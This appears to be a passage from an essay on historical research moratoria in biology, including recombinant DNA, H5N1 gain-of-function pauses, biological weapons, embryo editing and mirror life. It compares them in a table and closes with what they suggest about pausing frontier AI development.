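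The other main complaint is that scientists decided everything themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy said that they alone had imposed the moratorium and lifted it. A group of left-wing biologists wrote to the conference asking it to give a say to the technicians and cleaners who would be the first to fall ill. On this view, biologists paused mainly to keep control of their field, because they preferred their own rules to rules from Congress.

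Fear of outside regulation may be part of the reason the recombinant DNA moratorium worked. It gives researchers a selfish reason to restrain themselves, and self-interest lasts longer than sudden moral concern. Congress considered several bills to regulate recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none.

The public was excluded only briefly. Journalists attended Asilomar, and NIH held a public hearing before it issued its guidelines. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments. It appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, to study the question. After months of hearing from both sides, the board recommended allowing the research with a few precautions beyond those in the NIH guidelines. The scientists had reached much the same conclusion, which weakens the suspicion that their rules were merely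 self-serving. But the board was deciding how to regulate research already under way, and in an earlier debate the public might have considered whether to start it.

James Watson, who had signed the letter, later complained that the moratorium had been a mistake because the danger turned out to be imaginary. But nobody knew that in 1974, and finding out meant seven months without a few types of experiment, followed by some years of irritating rules.

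### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1, a type of bird flu, has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported making a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities and sometimes makes it more dangerous. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that terrorists might copy the method.

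On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in a letter that they would stop trying to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals for 60 days. Nobody polled flu researchers, so the share who favoured a pause is unknown, but the signers included the heads of both laboratories whose results had caused the alarm. They defended the work in the same letter, and wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments review the rules.

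The 60-day pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the signers declared it over in countries whose governments had settled their rules. American-funded researchers had to wait until 21 February, when, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government published its rules. No violation of the pause has come to light.

The pause held, but it is a modest example of restraint, because researchers who expect to resume soon, with better public relations, give up little by stopping. Both teams had already done their experiments, and they published them in full during 2012. Seven months after the pause ended, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for similar work on H7N9, another bird flu.

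### When the funder stops paying

American officials intervened more forcefully after laboratory safety lapses in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have exposed dozens of colleagues to anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that on 17 October the White House suspended new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) added that the White House asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily while advisers reassessed the risks.

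The field was openly divided. More than 300 scientists and others had signed a statement that July calling for such experiments to be curtailed until there was a proper assessment of their risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, defended the research and also collected many signatures. As the funder, NIH didn't need a majority of researchers to agree. It stopped 21 projects and later allowed ten of them to continue after deciding that they were safe enough or urgently useful.

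It is harder to say how much dangerous research the pause prevented. A foreign laboratory could still pay for an experiment that the government had stopped funding. Officials also had to decide which projects the pause covered. In 2016 NIH concluded that it did not cover American-funded work in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, because the agency did not expect the new viruses to be more dangerous to people. Critics still dispute that decision. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Science reported in 2019 that Fouchier and Kawaoka had both received approval to resume.

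After the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory accident, the rules became much stricter. The Biden administration widened the special reviews in 2024, as the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy was ready. His order allowed 120 days to write the policy, but the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

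The 2026 policy is a funding ban with no end date. It covers seven kinds of work on any biological agent, including making it more transmissible or harder to treat, if the results could seriously harm society. An independent body will review borderline projects. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-science money for up to five years.

The policy also gives the government some influence over research it doesn't pay for. A university that takes any federal life-science money must look for dangerous gain-of-function work in all its laboratories, whoever funds it, and report it every year. The government only encourages private companies that take no federal money to do the same, and officials acknowledge that stopping all such research would require a new law.

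Not all scientists who wanted tighter rules are pleased. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, as saying that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

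The suspended projects suggest that these complaints have some basis. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported in September that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had issued its own guidance, due in mid-November. The tuberculosis researchers have had to wait for officials to finish that guidance, whereas the scientists who called the 1974 pause also decided when to lift it.

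### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins. The army destroyed its stockpile over the next few years, and part of its main biological weapons research centre, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer laboratory.

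In 1967, some 5,000 scientists petitioned President Johnson to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons. Most worked in universities rather than on weapons, so they were not practitioners in the sense used here. Nobody seems to have polled the staff at Fort Detrick. The biologist Matthew Meselson, an organiser of the petition, knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and made the case to him directly.

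Meselson argued mainly from American self-interest. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, whereas germs were unreliable on a battlefield and cheap enough for much poorer countries to make. By perfecting them, the Americans would show other states how to threaten the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep biological weapons as an option, but the defense secretary did not, and Nixon could end the programme by himself because it belonged entirely to the government.

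Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, so his decision did not depend on trusting the Soviets. American compliance was good but imperfect. In 1975 a Senate inquiry learned that a CIA officer had defied Nixon's order by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people.

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, extended the ban to other states but provided for no inspections. Unlike the 1963 nuclear test treaty, it banned work that a government could easily hide, for example in an ordinary-looking drug factory.

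The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company but developed weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

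Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme. They assumed it continued in secret and thought they were catching up. Andrei Sakharov thought Stalin would have taken American restraint over the hydrogen bomb as a trick, and these Soviet weapons scientists did react that way to Nixon's announcement. Inspections of Fort Detrick might have changed some of their minds, but the Soviet government would then have had to accept inspections too.

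### Editing human embryos

Since 2012, scientists have been able to use CRISPR to change genes cheaply and precisely. Editing a sick adult's blood cells affects only that patient, but editing an embryo that becomes a child can also affect the child's descendants, so biologists call it heritable genome editing.

*Trust in Science* points out that the response to human embryo editing began much as the response to recombinant DNA had, with informal discussions that led to published appeals and then to a large conference. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company, and four colleagues published an appeal in the journal *Nature* asking scientists not to edit human embryos at all. Another group, which included Berg and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, discouraged only attempts to create a gene-edited child. That December the organisers of an international summit declared that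 it would be irresponsible to proceed with such attempts until the technique was safe and there was broad agreement in society, but they did not call for a moratorium.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Most scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many laboratories had the skills to do what he did, and nearly all of them held back, but it took only one to produce edited children. Bostrom and colleagues described this problem as the unilateralist's curse.

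He Jiankui tried to keep his work on gene-edited babies secret until he could publish, although several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not stop him. The desire to publish had protected the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, because anyone who broke it would have had to hide the result. In his case, the same desire encouraged him to go ahead, because he expected the work to make him famous. He announced the births on YouTube after reporters found out about them.

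In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg again, called for a formal moratorium on using the technique to create children. They suggested that countries commit to the moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then each decide whether to allow the practice. Others, including Doudna, preferred strict regulation. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

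Geneticists are more permissive than these appeals suggest. In 2017 Armsby and colleagues surveyed 500 members of genetics societies around the world. Only 32% supported clinical research that would transfer edited embryos to a womb, but 78% favoured eventually using heritable editing to treat disease. Most seem to have wanted a delay rather than a ban. The survey predates the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, and its respondents chose to take part, so it is a rough guide at best.

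Governments have done more than scientists to enforce restraint. In 2020 the ethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited heritable human genome editing, a few of them with exceptions. The United States has no outright ban, but since late 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial of it.

Investors are now funding companies that test these limits. By late 2025 at least three American start-ups were working towards heritable editing. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman. Preventive said it would do laboratory research first and would not rush into creating a child. But a company can look for a country with looser rules, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates.

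Commercial interests also favour delay. Lanphier's company wanted to treat patients by editing non-reproductive cells, and an alarming experiment on embryos could have turned the public against all gene editing. The therapy companies behind the 2025 appeal had the same interest. An industry can support a moratorium on a related product that could ruin the whole field's reputation.

### Mirror life

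Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives estimates of 10 to 30 years before somebody could.

Some biologists once found the prospect of mirror organisms exciting. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the Harvard geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror organisms could not interact with other life and would therefore be safe to experiment on. That same lack of interaction now looks like the main danger. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people,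 animals and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024 Church and 37 other scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe. They published a 299-page technical report at the same time and asked funders not to pay for such work, according to AAI (2025). *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that several of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. They changed course before anyone had a mirror organism to give up, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka paused after they had their results.

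Funders responded fairly quickly, and The Biologist reports that several in the United States have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Their refusal could matter a good deal, because earlier research in this direction relied on public money from Europe, the United States and China (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Ireland knew of no group still trying to build a mirror organism.

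Official bodies then took up the warning. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. The World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* in February 2026. An American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly declared that mirror organisms should never exist, according to the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026). The American policy of July 2026 includes mirror organisms in its funding ban, but a privately funded laboratory in the United States could still legally try to make one.

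Biologists have not yet agreed where to draw the line on mirror-life research. Mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and the WHO does not consider them a concern. Some scientists would stop at the mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, because it would be a large step towards a living cell. But a mirror ribosome could also produce useful drugs much more cheaply. Drawing the line earlier is safer but stops more useful research. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo where Japanese researchers trying to build artificial cells discussed what regulation they might face.

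The moratorium could also be hard to end. The scientists asked for evidence that mirror life is safe, but notes from an expert meeting convened by the British government record the view that people will not understand many of the risks "unless it comes into being". If that is right, the moratorium may in practice be permanent. Little would be lost if the WHO is correct that chemists can supply enough mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, are more hopeful about the organisms' uses and want the opportunities weighed alongside the dangers.

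### Comparing the cases

The entries in the table are rough judgements, especially on the number of groups and the cost of delay.

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Who controls the money | Commercial value at the time | Cost of delay | Ease of detection | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few, but rising fast | Mostly public funders | Little yet | Months of lost research | Good, through publications | An international conference |
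| H5N1, 2012–13 | A few dozen at most | Mostly public funders | Little | Perhaps slower pandemic preparation | Good, through publications | 60 days, then new government rules |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | A few dozen at most | US government, for its grantees | Little | As above, plus interrupted careers | Good for grantees, poor elsewhere | A risk review and a new policy |
| US gain-of-function limits since 2025 | Many, because the definition is broad | US government, for its grantees | Some, in drugs and vaccines | Possibly large, as with tuberculosis | Good for grantees, poor elsewhere | Agency guidance for suspended projects, none for the ban |
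| US biological weapons from 1969 | One national programme | US government | None | Small, given nuclear weapons | Poor from abroad | None |
| Soviet biological weapons from 1972 | One national programme | Soviet government | None | Loss of a weapon its leaders wanted | Poor | None |
| Heritable genome editing since 2015 | Many | Public funders and private investors | Potentially large | Later treatment for some families | Poor until a birth | Safety and broad agreement, or a fixed term |
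| Mirror life since 2024 | None yet | Mostly public funders | Little | Small, if chemists can make the molecules | Poor | Evidence that it is safe |

The people covered by these eight restrictions have largely obeyed six of them so far. The exceptions are the Soviet weapons programme and heritable editing. Low commercial value does not distinguish the six from the exceptions, because Soviet weapons had no commercial value either. Nor does having a small number of groups involved, since the Soviet government needed only one programme to break its promise. Violations were hard to detect in both exceptions, but they were also hard to detect under Nixon's renunciation, which held for other reasons.

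Control of the money fits the outcomes best. Work largely stopped where its funder wanted it to stop, or at least accepted a pause. By contrast, the Soviet government paid for weapons it wanted, and He Jiankui had enough money of his own not to depend on a funder who might refuse. This is close to a truism, though, since people who want to stop a programme and control its budget can usually be expected to succeed.

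How much a country stood to lose by holding back also fits these cases fairly well, but it is easy to judge with hindsight. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders had one too and reached the opposite conclusion. Saying that the United States had little to lose and the Soviet Union had a lot comes close to inferring the loss from what each government did.

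Eight cases can't show what causes a moratorium to hold. Suppose someone scores eight cases yes or no on six features that have no effect, with each score decided by a coin toss. Any one feature has about a 7% chance of matching success, or matching failure, in at least seven of the eight cases, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is about 35%. These cases are also famous, several of them because scientists showed restraint. A moratorium that nobody joined would leave little trace in the literature.

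A comparison within one field avoids some of these problems. Many of the same researchers worked on recombinant DNA in 1974 and 1977, and the technology had not changed much. In 1974 there was no product in sight, and nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. By 1977 several teams wanted to be the first to make insulin, and one broke the rules. The rules had also become more detailed, and more people were doing the work, so some violations were likely anyway. Still, this comparison is better evidence than anything in the table that commercial rivalry makes restraint harder.

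The pauses of 1974, 2012 and 2014 gave people time to write rules, and all three ended with most of the work resuming, as their supporters had said it could. None of them shows that scientists or funders can hold back a valuable technology for decades. Nixon's decision has lasted that long, but he gave up something his own advisers considered nearly useless.

### Which features frontier AI shares

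Frontier AI has one of the features that helped biologists, in that a small number of people could agree to a pause. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, probably fewer than the number of groups that could have worked on H5N1 in 2012. But AI also resembles the harder cases, because outsiders can't easily detect a training run and "until it is safe" is as hard to define for AI as for embryo editing.

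The biggest difference between AI and these cases in biology is money. No public agency pays for most frontier AI research, so no agency can stop it by withholding grants as NIH did in 2014. AI companies have products that already earn billions of dollars and investors who expect growth, whereas Cohen and Boyer had nothing to sell in 1974. The companies would therefore lose far more from a delay than the biologists did. Patients and other users could also lose more, if AI brings the benefits its developers expect.

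AI companies can also profit from a model without publishing how they trained it, and could gain from a secret training run by using the model internally. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have had to reveal the violation to get any credit for the work.

Berg doubted that scientists could easily repeat Asilomar. He wrote in Nature in 2008 that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists had since gone to work for companies that put commercial interests first. Nearly all practitioners at the frontier of AI work for such companies.
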